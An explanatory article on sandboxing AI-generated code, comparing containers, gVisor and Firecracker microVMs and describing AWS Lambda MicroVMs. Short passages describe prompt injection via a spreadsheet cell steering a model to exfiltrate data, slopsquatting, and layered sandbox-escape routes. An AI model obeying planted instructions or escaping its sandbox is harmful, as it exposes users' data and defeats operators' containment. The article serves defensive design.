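# Isolated virtual machines as sandboxes for AI-generated and untrusted code

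## Why untrusted code is given its own virtual machine

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Cloud companies have long needed sandboxes to run their customers' code. Language models now write and run programs too, so chat assistants, data-analysis tools and coding agents also need sandboxes (an agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands and running code in a loop). One common sandbox is the microVM, a virtual machine with its own operating-system core and very few virtual devices, small enough that a service can start a fresh one for every user or session. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents, lists Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the users of microVMs.

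### A spreadsheet and the program that reads it

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures to a chat assistant and asks which region did worst last year. Adding up ten thousand rows calls for a program, so the model writes one in Python and the service runs it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude, *Code execution tool*, says that the user uploads a CSV or Excel file through a file interface, Claude writes a Python file, and a Bash command starts it. Every command runs on the provider's side, in what Anthropic calls a sandboxed container with no internet access, and the output returns to the model. OpenAI's Code Interpreter works similarly. According to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, the model reads the output and rewrites the program when a run fails, so it may write several programs to answer one question.

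The program therefore runs on the provider's server, which may well be running other customers' programs at the same time. Python does not restrict it to the spreadsheet, so it can list every directory it has access to, read environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and access keys), delete files, open network connections, or fill the disk until the other programs stall.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) turns these possibilities into 51 tests, most of them small Python programs that each attempt one such action. Nineteen try to gather information about the system and its files, seventeen to alter the filesystem, eight to communicate with the outside, and seven to do something destructive, such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down. Rabin and colleagues ran the suite on an installation of Dyff, an open-source framework for evaluating models.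 The restrictions largely held, but the tests revealed environment variables, visible from inside the sandbox, that needed a closer look. They note that many of the 51 actions succeed even in a well-configured sandbox because ordinary programs need them, for example to find out the time zone. The suite is therefore more useful for checking whether a configuration matches what its operator intended than for deciding whether a sandbox passes or fails.

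### Three sources of danger

The most common source of harm is a mistake by the model. Its code might delete the wrong directory during clean-up, or fill the disk by writing temporary files in an endless loop.

Another risk is instructions hidden in the material the model reads. The model receives the user's question and the contents of the spreadsheet as the same kind of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. Someone who can insert a sentence into a cell, or into a web page the model opens, may be able to steer the code the model writes next. This attack is called prompt injection, and the likely victim here is the user.

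The third source is a malicious user or malicious software. A malicious user of a code-running service can simply ask it to run harmful code. A malicious package can do harm when a program imports it. Fedora Magazine, in an article on running coding agents in microVMs, mentions "slopsquatting", in which an attacker publishes a package under a name that models tend to invent and waits for a model to install it. Anthropic's sandbox prevents this because it has no internet access, so programs can import only the libraries already there. Rabin and colleagues describe another variant, in which a developer deliberately trains a model to insert harmful code into its output.

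A request to delete a file reaches the server in the same form whether it comes from a bug, an instruction planted in text the model read, or a malicious user. Designers usually plan for the malicious user, because a boundary strong enough to contain a deliberate attack will also contain a mistake.

### Why reading the code first does not remove the need

Few people keep up the habit of reading each program before it runs, which is the obvious alternative to isolating it. A Fedora Magazine writer remarks that approving every command "gets annoying really quickly", and *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a style of development in which programmers judge AI-written code by watching what it does, without inspecting it line by line.

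Even a patient reviewer can miss dangerous code. What a program does depends on the data it reads and the packages it imports, and the reviewer of a twenty-line script sees neither. Some flaws are also too subtle to notice by reading the code. If the user is the attacker, asking them for approval does not protect anyone else on the server. Review is still needed for things a sandbox cannot check, such as whether the totals in a report are right or whether the user wanted a column deleted.

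OpenAI's rules for outside security researchers also treat the sandbox's boundary as the place where protection is needed. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (2024) that the company would not pay for reports of running code inside the Code Interpreter sandbox, because that is what the product is for. A report qualified only if the code ran outside the sandbox.

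### One file, three routes to the disk

How much protection a boundary gives depends on the software that enforces it. The differences show up in a single operation, opening the file sales.csv, which is the first useful thing the Python program does.

A program can do arithmetic in its own memory without help, but it depends on the kernel for nearly everything else. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, devices and processes. A system call is a program's request to the kernel for a service, such as opening a file. The host is the physical machine with its operating system, and a guest is a virtual machine running on it.

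#### Through a container

A container is a set of processes that the host kernel keeps apart from one another and from the rest of the machine, while serving all of them itself. It gives each container a private view of files, process numbers and network interfaces, caps its share of memory and processor time, and can apply a seccomp filter, a Linux rule set that lists the system calls a process may make. (Product documentation uses the word more loosely. OpenAI defines the "container" of its Code Interpreter as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", so the label alone does not reveal the mechanism.)

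In a strict container, the request to open sales.csv goes straight from the Python process to the host kernel. The kernel checks the call against the filter, looks up the name in the container's view of the filesystem, checks permissions, and returns a file descriptor, a number the program uses to read the file. The host kernel does all of this with arguments that the untrusted program chose. An attacker therefore has to defeat only the host kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for AI agents, states that one vulnerability in it is enough for an escape. Dirty Cow was a flaw of this kind, a timing error in the Linux kernel that gave an ordinary program control over memory belonging to the system.

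Operators can reduce the exposure by blocking more system calls, but doing so breaks programs that need those calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), Amazon's paper on the software underlying Lambda, cites 15 different system calls for a trivial Linux program and 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation to run without problems. A service that promises to run any Python program must allow a number much closer to 224, including the calls that open files.

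#### Through gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed and released as open source, is a userspace kernel: an ordinary program that answers a sandboxed program's system calls in place of the host kernel. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements a large part of Linux in Go, a language that rules out many memory errors. A second process, the Gofer, runs outside the sandbox and controls which files the Sentry can reach.

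When the Python program tries to open sales.csv, gVisor intercepts the call before the host kernel can act on it. The Sentry looks up the path in its own records and applies its own rules. If the file is in a host directory that the operator has made available, the Sentry must then get it from the host. In the original design, the Gofer opened the file, and a seccomp filter blocked the Sentry from doing so itself. Since June 2023, the default has been a mode called directfs, in which the Gofer gives the Sentry file descriptors for the permitted directories and the Sentry opens files beneath them with its own system calls to the host.

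gVisor introduced directfs for speed, because a round trip to the Gofer for every file operation was too slow (gVisor, 2023). The Sentry still may not follow symbolic links when it opens a host file, and it cannot reach the host's process-information files. It also starts in an empty view of the filesystem, so it can reach host files only through the descriptors the Gofer gives it. The developers concede that directfs relies less on system-call filters and more on Linux's own filesystem isolation. Operators can switch directfs off, which increases security but reduces performance, according to gVisor's *Filesystem* page.

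An attacker must first compromise the Sentry, gVisor's own kernel. This alone gains the attacker little, because it mostly gives access to files the program could already open. To get further, the attacker must also compromise the host kernel, using only the limited set of system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The gVisor project stresses that the Sentry and Linux share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work against both.

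#### Through a microVM

In a microVM, the program's system call goes to the guest kernel, a complete Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel looks up sales.csv in a filesystem on a virtual disk. If the file's contents are already in its memory, it returns them to the program. Otherwise, it requests blocks from the disk by number. The processor then suspends the guest and hands control to KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines with the processor's hardware support. KVM passes the request to the virtual machine monitor (VMM), the host program that set up the virtual machine and supplies its virtual devices. The VMM makes a read call to the host kernel for the matching part of the file that serves as the virtual disk, then copies the bytes into the guest's memory.

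For disk access, the guest and host exchange only block numbers and bytes, not file names. Agache and colleagues chose this arrangement for security when they built Firecracker, Amazon's VMM for microVMs. A guest that can request only blocks never reaches much of the host's filesystem code, which is large and complex. The microVM set-up in Fedora Magazine instead mounts the developer's project directory from the host into the guest, which is convenient but loses some of that protection.

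Agache and colleagues treat the guest kernel as untrusted from the outset, and hostile code that takes it over has gained nothing on the host. To reach the host, the attacker has to defeat the VMM or KVM. A flaw in the VMM gives the attacker control of one host process, with that process's rights. If the operator has confined that process tightly, the attacker still has to get past the host kernel. A flaw in KVM is worse, since KVM is part of the host kernel.

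*SideKernel* slightly overstates the isolation when it describes the host's kernel as "not reachable" from a microVM. The guest cannot call the host kernel directly, but the kernel still does work to serve the guest's requests. gVisor's *Security Model* makes this point about both virtual machines and the Sentry, and adds that some device emulation inside the host kernel is more complex than a simple system call and that VMMs often run without any confinement of their own. The gVisor developers have a product to defend, but the objection is sound, and they also call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation". The structural case for the microVM over the container is strong. The diagram is much less useful for comparing a microVM with gVisor, because that comparison depends on how much code is at the boundary and how carefully it was written and confined.

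### Four guarantees

People who call a sandbox "secure" may have any of four promises in mind, and a virtual machine does not serve them equally well.

The three routes test whether the sandbox prevents code from escaping to the host. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* defines an escape as an issue that lets arbitrary code run on the host machine. Being able to read or change the host's files from inside the guest also counts as an escape. Preventing escapes is what a virtual machine does best, unless there is a flaw in the VMM, KVM or the hardware. A Fedora Magazine article still warns that a microVM is "not a bulletproof boundary".

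A sandbox must keep code from reading the data of other tenants, the customers whose work shares the hardware. An escape can expose that data, but it can also leak without one. Programs on one processor share caches and other circuits, and a program can sometimes infer a neighbour's secrets from how long its own operations take. These leaks are called side channels, and the gVisor developers note that code in a virtual machine may exploit them like any other code. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes similar timing leaks through files shared by sandboxes that start from the same image. Data can also leak if a service gives a used sandbox to the next customer with the previous customer's data still in it, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a separate, short-lived sandbox for each session.

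A sandbox should keep one tenant's runaway loop from exhausting shared resources and slowing everybody else. A virtual machine helps by starting with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of virtual processors. Disk and network traffic need separate limits, which Firecracker can apply to each virtual device. The protection is still only partial. Lambda commits more processor time than its servers have, because most customers are idle at any moment, and Agache and colleagues call this "fundamentally a statistical bet".

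A virtual machine does not by itself stop untrusted code from sending the user's data to outsiders. The spreadsheet has to be inside the sandbox for the code to analyse it. If a hidden instruction leads the model to write a program that reads the sales figures and posts them to a stranger's website, the program uses a file it is allowed to read and a connection it is allowed to open. It does not attack the VMM, so even a perfect virtual machine would let the traffic through. Operators can stop it by controlling egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox, which they set separately from the choice of isolation. The setting can differ between features of one company's product. The sandbox in Anthropic's developer documentation has no internet access, but the file-creation feature released in the company's Claude app in September 2025 did. The announcement, which Willison quotes, warned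 users that this "may put your data at risk" and told them to monitor their chats closely.

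## How Firecracker builds a microVM and what each part confines

Lambda runs a customer's function, often a few lines of Python, in response to an event such as a web request, without the customer having to manage a server. In the service's first design, each customer had separate virtual machines, and each function ran in a Linux container inside them. Virtual machines therefore isolated customers from each other, but functions belonging to the same customer were isolated only by containers that shared a kernel.

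Agache and colleagues explain why Amazon gave this up. Containers forced a choice between blocking system calls and running customers' code unchanged, and many Lambda functions include arbitrary Linux programs. The virtual machines came in fixed sizes, which made it hard to pack a changing mix of functions into them efficiently. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), customers also wanted faster scaling and shorter delays, which Amazon saw no way to provide on traditional virtual machines. Amazon open-sourced Firecracker in late 2018 and began moving Lambda onto it the same year.

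### Six requirements for the replacement

Amazon judged the candidates by six criteria:

- **Isolation:** functions can safely share hardware, with protection against privilege escalation, leaks and covert channels (hidden signals between two programs that should not be able to communicate).
- **Overhead and density:** thousands of functions fit on one machine with little waste.
- **Performance:** a function runs about as fast as it would directly on the hardware, whatever its neighbours are doing.
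- **Compatibility:** any Linux program or library works without changes.
- **Fast switching:** the service can start new functions and clear away old ones quickly.
- **Soft allocation:** the service can promise more processor time and memory than the server has, because each function consumes only what it needs.

Containers did well on density and switching but badly on isolation and compatibility. Conventional virtual machines had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Language runtimes such as V8, a JavaScript engine, can run several customers' code in one process but cannot run arbitrary Linux programs. Unikernels, which replace the full kernel with a much smaller one, start quickly but would not run unmodified Linux code.

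Firecracker had to let thousands of functions share a server. A large server had 1 TB of memory and the smallest Lambda function used 128 MB, so it took about 8,000 of the smallest functions to fill one. Amazon initially aimed to keep memory overhead to 10% of a function's size, which is less than 13 MB for the smallest.

Soft allocation explains why Amazon wanted so many functions on each server. Memory makes up roughly 40% of a server's capital cost, and an idle function needs only memory, so it should cost 40% as much as a busy one if Amazon can sell its processor time to someone else in the meantime. A server running more functions needs less spare processor capacity relative to its average demand. Suppose each of N independent functions uses one unit of processor time on average, with a standard deviation of two. Total demand then has a mean of N and a standard deviation of 2√N, and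 a server needs capacity about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean to meet demand 99.99% of the time. That is 174 units for 100 functions, or 74% above the average, and about 1,235 units for 1,000 functions, or 24% above it.

The saving disappears if the functions all become busy together, as functions from one application tend to do, so Lambda does best when it mixes unrelated customers on each server. Agache and colleagues tested promising functions more than 20 times the processor time and memory available, and ran ratios as high as 10 in production. This mixing puts thousands of strangers' programs side by side, so the isolation between them has to be strong.

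### The program and the guest kernel

Each Lambda server runs hundreds or thousands of microVMs. Each microVM contains a single customer function, a minimal Linux system and a small control process called the shim, which receives requests and returns results.

The guest kernel applies the ordinary Linux permission rules, so a program without administrator rights cannot read the administrator's files or interfere with the shim. An attacker who gets past these rules controls everything in that microVM, including the customer's data and any access keys, and can send any request to the virtual devices, but still cannot reach other customers' data. Amazon can leave all of the guest kernel's features on because nothing outside the microVM depends on that kernel being secure.

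The microVM boundary does not separate successive requests to the same function, because Lambda reuses both the microVM and the process inside it. Agache and colleagues demonstrate this reuse with a function that adds one to a counter and returns a higher number at each call. Lambda recycles each microVM after at most 12 hours and never gives it to a different function. Requests from two end users of one customer's application may still run in the same microVM, and a carelessly written function could leave the first user's data accessible to code handling the second user's request. To avoid this, a service that runs model-written code for many people would need a separate microVM for each user or session.

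An attacker who controls the guest could also get out without exploiting a flaw in KVM or Firecracker. The shim exchanges messages over a network connection with the MicroManager, a host program that manages all the microVMs on that server. The attacker can send the MicroManager malformed replies, and if it mishandled one, the attacker might gain influence over a program that serves many customers. Agache and colleagues therefore identify this protocol as an important security boundary. Any service that runs code for a model needs a similar channel to return the output.

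### The processor and KVM

The processor uses page tables to translate the addresses a program uses into physical memory addresses. The guest kernel can write anything into its own page tables, but on a processor with virtualization hardware, such as Intel's VT-x, the resulting addresses go through a second translation that KVM controls. KVM includes only this guest's memory in that translation. If the guest tries an address outside that memory, the processor suspends the guest and hands control to KVM.

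This layer keeps a hostile guest kernel away from the host's memory and from other guests. The processor handles most of this itself, so ordinary computation runs at nearly full speed. An older copy of the Firecracker specification guarantees compute-only programs more than 95% of bare-metal speed.

A failure in KVM would be the most damaging, because KVM is part of the host kernel and every guest on the server would be exposed. The confinement around the Firecracker process would not help, since the attack would bypass that process.

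### The Firecracker process and its devices

KVM supplies virtual processors and memory, and Firecracker adds a disk and a network connection. Firecracker runs as one ordinary host process per microVM, with a thread for each virtual processor and a separate management thread, according to the Linux news site LWN. The operator configures the machine through a local programming interface and can stop it by killing the process.

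Most VMMs for KVM-based container projects had been built on QEMU, a general-purpose program that has more than 1.4 million lines of code and emulates over 40 devices. Amazon's engineers instead started from crosvm, the VMM in Google's Chrome OS, and removed code. By 2020 Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It had no BIOS, USB, graphics or PCI (the standard connection for add-on devices). It could not move a running machine to another server, and it would have needed significant changes to boot Windows.

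Firecracker kept four devices: a network card, a disk, a serial port for text output, and part of a keyboard controller, which the AWS Open Source Blog calls a one-button keyboard. The keyboard took fewer than 50 lines of code and the serial port about 250. The disk took around 1,400 because it had to be fast and disks are more complicated.

The network card and disk use virtio, an open standard for virtual devices. Virtio drivers are written for virtual devices, whereas a traditional VMM imitates a real disk controller, which the guest's driver operates as if it were hardware. To read part of sales.csv, the guest's virtio disk driver places a request in a queue in the guest's memory, giving the position on the disk, the amount of data and where to put it, and then signals Firecracker. Firecracker checks the request, fetches the data and marks the request as finished.

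An attacker inside the guest can write anything into that queue, so every value in it is untrusted input. A guest has its best chance of corrupting the Firecracker process through the device code. That process serves only the attacker's own microVM, and the confinement around it would still hold if the process were corrupted.

Firecracker also limits how many disk operations, network packets and bytes each device handles per second. Each limiter holds a stock of tokens that refills at a steady rate. A request uses tokens and waits when none are left, although the operator can allow short bursts. Amazon put the limits in the device code because each request takes processor time in Firecracker and the host kernel, and a hostile guest would ignore any limit it was supposed to apply to itself.

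The device list has grown since 2020. Firecracker added optional PCI support in September 2025, then a persistent-memory device and a way to add memory to a running machine in December 2025. The June 2026 release includes a preview of adding and removing devices while the guest runs. Each feature gives the guest more code to attack. According to Debian's entry for *CVE-2026-5747*, a memory error in the PCI code might have let a guest administrator run code on the host. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed the error.

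### Why the guest gets a disk instead of a shared folder

The crosvm code that Amazon started from let the guest open files in a host directory through a protocol called 9p, but Amazon removed this feature. Sharing a directory would often be more convenient, since a service could put the user's spreadsheet there and collect the finished chart afterwards.

With a shared folder, the host has to carry out the guest's file operations. It must look up names, follow or refuse links, check permissions, rename files, and handle two programs changing the same directory at once. A mistake in any of these might expose a file outside the folder or let the guest attack the host's filesystem code. This danger led Agache and colleagues to offer only a disk.

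When the guest requests disk blocks by number, the host only has to check that they lie within the disk. If an attacker corrupts the filesystem on that disk, the guest kernel may crash, but the host doesn't interpret the damaged data. The operator loses this protection by mounting a used disk directly on the host, for example to retrieve a chart, because the host kernel then has to interpret a filesystem that untrusted code has written.

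Some host filesystem code still runs if the virtual disk is a file on the host. The host kernel reads and writes that one file at positions the guest chooses. The design's main drawback is inconvenience, since a service has to put the spreadsheet on the disk before the machine starts or send it in over the network.

### The jailer

Amazon assumed that Firecracker might contain a flaw that let a guest take over the Firecracker process. A small program called the jailer therefore starts Firecracker with very few rights, to limit what an attacker could gain from such a takeover. The jailer needs administrator privileges, but it runs before the guest boots, when no untrusted code is running.

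According to the Firecracker project's documentation, the jailer closes any open files it inherited, apart from standard input, output and error, and creates a directory for this microVM. It copies the Firecracker program into the directory so that the new process shares no memory with other Firecracker processes. By default it limits the process to 2,048 open files, and it can place the process in a cgroup, a Linux feature that caps memory use and processor time.

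The jailer then makes the new directory the root of the process's filesystem and detaches the host's original one. (Administrators call this a chroot, after the system call that changes the root.) The directory contains the device files for KVM and the network, and anything the operator has put there, such as the disk image. Finally, the jailer switches from the administrator's account to an unprivileged one the operator has chosen, and starts Firecracker.

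Linux namespaces give a process its own view of a resource that processes on the host normally share. The jailer always creates a namespace for the filesystem, but it joins a separate network namespace or creates a separate process namespace only if the operator asks for it. Leaving out these options makes the jail weaker than the one Amazon described in 2020, which included both.

In 2020, the seccomp filter around Firecracker allowed 24 system calls, with further checks on their arguments, and 30 ioctls, 22 of them needed for KVM. An ioctl is a command to a particular device. All ioctls go through a single system call, so a filter that checked only the call's name would allow every device command. QEMU, by comparison, could require up to 270 different system calls.

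Agache and colleagues present the filter as part of the jailer. The project now describes filtering as a feature of Firecracker itself, with a different filter for each kind of thread, and does not include it in the jailer's documented steps. Firecracker's *Changelog* lists options to replace the default filters or turn them off, so starting Firecracker through the jailer does not guarantee that a filter is in force.

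An attacker who takes over a properly jailed process can reach the disk image and network connection of one microVM, most of which was already accessible from inside the guest. To go further, the attacker needs a flaw in the host kernel that the permitted system calls can trigger. If the attacker finds one, the other guests on that server have no remaining protection.

### Speed and overhead in 2020 and since

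Agache and colleagues compared Firecracker with QEMU and with Cloud Hypervisor, an Intel project that shares much of Firecracker's code. All three ran on an Amazon server with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory.

The clearest difference was in memory overhead. Firecracker used about 3 MB per process beyond the memory assigned to the guest, Cloud Hypervisor 13 MB, and QEMU 131 MB. QEMU would have more than doubled the memory required for a 128 MB function. For 8,000 such functions, the overhead would have been over 1 TB with QEMU and about 24 GB with Firecracker. These figures exclude the guest kernel's memory, which comes out of the amount assigned to the guest.

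Firecracker's published start time was under 125 ms. In the tests, a pre-configured Firecracker process booted about twice as fast as QEMU, and Cloud Hypervisor was slightly faster than Firecracker. When 50 machines started at once, 99% of the pre-configured Firecracker machines had booted within 146 ms.

Much of that speed came from Amazon's guest kernel, which had almost no drivers. The standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 ms longer in the same set-up. Adding a network card added another 20 ms. The measurement ended when the guest started its first process, so a service that then has to start Python and load a data-analysis library will take longer to return an answer.

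Disk and network performance were much worse than on the bare hardware. Firecracker completed about 13,000 small random reads a second, while the host completed more than 340,000. Firecracker handled disk requests one at a time, at about 77 microseconds each, so it could not use a fast disk's full capacity. A single network connection received about 15 Gb/s, compared with 44 Gb/s on the host and almost 24 Gb/s under QEMU.

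Firecracker's write speeds looked better than they should have because it did not force data onto the physical disk when the guest requested it. A write that the guest treated as saved could therefore be lost if the server failed. That risk is tolerable for a temporary disk but would be a serious problem for a service that promised to keep a user's files.

The project's published start-up and memory figures have barely changed. In December 2025, Firecracker's home page, *Secure and fast microVMs for serverless computing*, still listed a start-up time of 125 ms, less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, and up to 150 new machines a second on each host. According to the specification, the first two figures apply to a machine with two virtual processors, 256 MiB of memory and a kernel tuned for Firecracker. The start-up time runs from the command to boot the guest, so it excludes the time needed to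 launch the Firecracker process, typically 12 ms and sometimes as much as 60 ms.

Firecracker's input and output have improved. The project's undated Firecracker network measurements reach 25 Gb/s, but they are not directly comparable with the 2020 test because they used eight virtual processors and six simultaneous connections, while the 2020 test used two processors and at most ten connections. The average round trip to another server rose from 0.198 to 0.321 ms when one end was in a microVM, or about 0.06 ms more in each direction. For disks, Firecracker's *Releases* refers to an asynchronous engine, which can start a request before the previous one finishes, and the changelog lists a setting that makes the disk honour the guest's requests to save data permanently.

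### How many machines to keep ready

Even 125 ms was too slow for Lambda when a user was waiting, so each server keeps a small pool of microVMs that have already booted. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average size of the pool:

machines in the pool = machines needed per second × seconds to create one

If each machine takes 125 ms to create, a service that starts 8 machines a second needs a pool of 8 × 0.125 = 1 machine, and one that starts 400 a second needs 400 × 0.125 = 50. Each host can create at most 150 machines a second, so the larger service needs at least three hosts, with about 17 pooled machines on each. With the standard Ubuntu kernel, creation would take roughly 1.025 seconds, and the same service would need 410 pooled machines. Shortening creation, for example by restoring a snapshot instead of booting, shrinks the pool in proportion.

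The law gives an average, and a pool of exactly that size would often run out. Suppose requests arrive at random at 8 a second, and the service starts building a replacement each time it hands out a machine. With a pool of one, a request has to wait whenever another came in the previous 125 ms, which happens about 63% of the time. For fewer than 1% of requests to wait, the pool needs five machines, including any still booting. At 400 a second, about 70 are enough, which is only 40% above the average, compared with five times the average at 8 a second.

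### How much code the isolation depends on

A microVM's security depends on its trusted computing base, which is all the code that has to work correctly for the isolation to hold. The VMM is only part of that code. Amazon Science emphasises that Firecracker has 96% less code than QEMU, but that figure compares only the VMMs, so it doesn't mean that the whole trusted computing base is 96% smaller.

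Agache and colleagues count another 120,000 lines for KVM, more than twice as many as Firecracker has. Adding KVM to both sides gives about 170,000 lines for Firecracker and 1.52 million for QEMU, so the reduction falls to 89%. Firecracker also relies on the host's Linux kernel to schedule virtual processors, manage memory, read the disk and carry network traffic, so the kernel has to be added too. Amazon chose this design because good schedulers take decades to write and its staff already knew how to run Linux. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that Firecracker therefore "inherits a larger trusted compute base".

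Counting every line of the host kernel would overstate the code exposed to a guest, which can influence only some of it. Agache and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and say that in their experience a VMM mostly uses that code. This is a reasonable argument for expecting fewer flaws on the paths Firecracker uses. It is weaker than a measurement, because the only evidence given for the overlap is Amazon's experience, and because an attacker will look for unusual inputs that ordinary use never produces.

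The reduction also applies to the VMM, which already has the jail behind it as a second barrier. KVM has no such barrier behind it and is the same under any VMM. Unikraft, a company that sells virtual-machine technology, published *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, which argues on similar grounds that "microVM" describes a light VMM and does not imply stronger isolation. This is right about the hardware boundary, which is the same as for any other KVM machine, but it goes a little too far, because having fewer devices gives a guest fewer ways to attack the VMM.

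iximiuz Labs' online lesson *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* is unavailable because the site switched off nested virtualization (running virtual machines inside other virtual machines) after a series of serious vulnerabilities in KVM and the Linux kernel. Improving Firecracker's own code would not have fixed these vulnerabilities, because they were in software that Firecracker depends on.

The Firecracker project warns operators that security depends on a well-configured Linux host, so keeping the host patched is part of the isolation. Amazon built its Lambda fleet with patching in mind. Its engineers shut each server down and restart it from a new system image, then check that the patch has reached the whole fleet. They do not update servers in place because they found it extremely difficult to keep software consistent across a large fleet that way.

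## How AWS Lambda MicroVMs give each session its own machine

Lambda already ran every function in a Firecracker microVM, but customers could not control when that machine started, paused or ended. On 22 June 2026, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, announced Lambda MicroVMs, which gives customers that control. The service is for developers whose applications run code written by users or by a model. For example, a company offering the sales-spreadsheet assistant can launch a separate machine for each user or session.

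### The gap between the existing services

AWS's launch post, *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, explains why existing services were unsuitable. Ordinary cloud virtual machines isolate code well but, unlike Firecracker ones, take minutes to start. Containers start in seconds but need a lot of hardening before they can run untrusted code safely.

Lambda functions already had this isolation, but they suit short requests better than a session the user keeps coming back to. A function normally has to finish within 15 minutes. According to AWS's comparison of the two services, a function's data might not survive from one request to the next, so the assistant might have to reload the spreadsheet for every question. Lambda's durable functions can wait for up to a year, but they save the results of completed steps, not a running program's memory.

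Yan Cui, a consultant on cloud software, describes companies building their own substitutes for such a service, for example by writing software to manage virtual machines or by running Firecracker on rented servers. The new service mostly saves them that work. One Reddit commenter, quoted in InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution*, doubted that it allowed any entirely new kind of application.

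AWS also had a fairly similar product, AgentCore Runtime, which runs agents in Firecracker microVMs for up to eight hours. Cui explains that AgentCore assigns sessions to machines automatically but restricts what can run inside them. Lambda MicroVMs gives developers a full Linux system but leaves them to assign sessions to machines themselves.

### From a Dockerfile to a running session

The developer provides a Dockerfile, a list of commands that install software and name the program to run. Lambda runs those commands, starts the application, and saves the machine's memory and disk as a Firecracker snapshot, which AWS calls an image. For the spreadsheet assistant, the application could be a small server that accepts Python code, runs it and returns the output. The snapshot would include Python with a data-analysis library already loaded.

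The Japanese company Classmethod tested this process the day after the announcement. In its *New Feature* (2026), building an image for a minimal web application took about three minutes. The developer waits for this build only when creating a new version of the image.

When a user opens a session, the developer's server asks Lambda to launch a machine from the image. The application is already running when the machine starts. Before letting in any requests, Lambda calls a hook, an address inside the machine that the application can use to trigger preparation code. According to AWS's *Running and using MicroVMs*, this call can carry up to 16 KB of text for that machine alone, such as a user's identifier or a temporary link to a file. The application should also create its random values at this point, because all machines launched from the same snapshot start identical.

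AWS calls the launch near-instant, but it took about ten seconds in Classmethod's single informal test, which is weak evidence of the typical delay. If ten seconds were typical, a service launching 8 machines a second would need an average of 80 in its pool by Little's law, compared with 1 at Firecracker's 125 ms. The developer would pay for those machines while they sat unused. Lambda would also have sent the launch text before the machine was assigned to a user, so the user's details would have to arrive in a later request.

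Each machine has its own public HTTPS address, and every request to it must include an access token. The token works for one machine, for a limited time, and only on the ports the developer has chosen. (A port is a numbered channel on which a program listens for connections.) Lambda sends all requests for an address to the same machine, so a returning user reaches the same files and running programs.

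When the user is inactive, Lambda can suspend the machine. It first calls another hook so the application can finish writing data and close its network connections, then saves the memory and disk. Programs stop where they are. The next request can wake the machine automatically. Lambda restores the machine and calls a resume hook before delivering the request. If the restoration fails, the caller gets an error.

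In Classmethod's test, a suspended machine took about 2.6 seconds to answer a request, including the network connection. AWS says the delay depends on how much data it has to restore and how long the hook takes, so a session with a large spreadsheet in memory could take longer. The test application only returned "Hello, World!" and had no user data to lose, so the test didn't confirm that the application's state survived, although InfoQ cites it as confirmation. A counter or an uploaded file would have been a better check.

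Finally, the developer can terminate the machine, or Lambda terminates it when a time limit runs out. The image remains available for other sessions until the developer deletes it.

### One session under AWS's example policy

Under the policy in AWS's launch post, Lambda suspends the machine after 900 seconds without traffic. If a request arrives within the next 300 seconds, Lambda resumes the machine automatically. Otherwise, Lambda terminates it. Suppose a user opens the spreadsheet assistant at 10:00, works until 10:12, comes back at 10:30 and leaves for good at 10:40.

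| Time | Event | Memory and running programs | Disk | Connections | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Developer builds the image | Lambda saves them with the application running | Lambda saves it | No users yet | Image storage |
| 10:00 | Launch | Start from the saved state | Starts as in the image | Users can connect once the hook succeeds | Compute begins |
| 10:12 | User stops sending requests | Keep running | Keeps the user's files | Can stay open | Compute continues |
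| 10:27 | Idle limit, suspension | Lambda saves and stops them | Lambda saves it | Application should close them first | Compute stops, snapshot storage begins |
| 10:30 | New request, resumption | Continue from the same point | As the user left it | Application checks and reopens them | Compute begins again |
| 10:40 | User leaves | Keep running | Keeps the user's files | Can stay open | Compute continues |
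| 10:55 | Idle limit, suspension | Lambda saves and stops them | Lambda saves it | Application should close them first | Compute stops, snapshot storage begins |
| 11:00 | Suspended limit, termination | Lost | Lost | Closed | Charges for the machine end |

Under this policy, everything in the session disappears 20 minutes after the last request. A user who returned at 11:05 would need a new machine and have to upload the spreadsheet again, unless the application had saved a copy elsewhere. The short limit is convenient for a demonstration but too short for a user who takes a lunch break. An example in the developer guide sets the suspended limit to 1,800 seconds, which keeps the session for 45 minutes after the last request.

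The user was active for 22 minutes, but the machine ran for 52 because it twice sat idle for 15 minutes before suspending. Another Reddit commenter, also quoted by InfoQ, estimated that running the smallest configuration for a full day would cost $3.03. At that rate, the session would cost about 11 cents, more than half of it for idle time. AWS also charges for writing, storing and reading snapshots, and for data transfer.

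Developers can reduce the wait before suspension to as little as 60 seconds, according to AWS's *IdlePolicy*. But if they change nothing else, Lambda will terminate the machine six minutes after the last request. To keep the original 20 minutes, they would have to raise the limit on suspended time to 1,140 seconds. Users would also have to wait more often for the machine to resume, because it would suspend after only a minute without requests.

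Lambda treats a machine as idle when no traffic arrives at its address, even if the processor is busy. Suppose the user starts a 25-minute calculation in the background and sends no more requests. Lambda suspends the machine after 15 minutes and terminates it after 20, so the calculation never finishes. AWS advises developers to turn off automatic suspension or allow a longer wait for such work. Conversely, a browser tab that checks for results every minute will keep the machine running, which costs money, even if the user has gone home.

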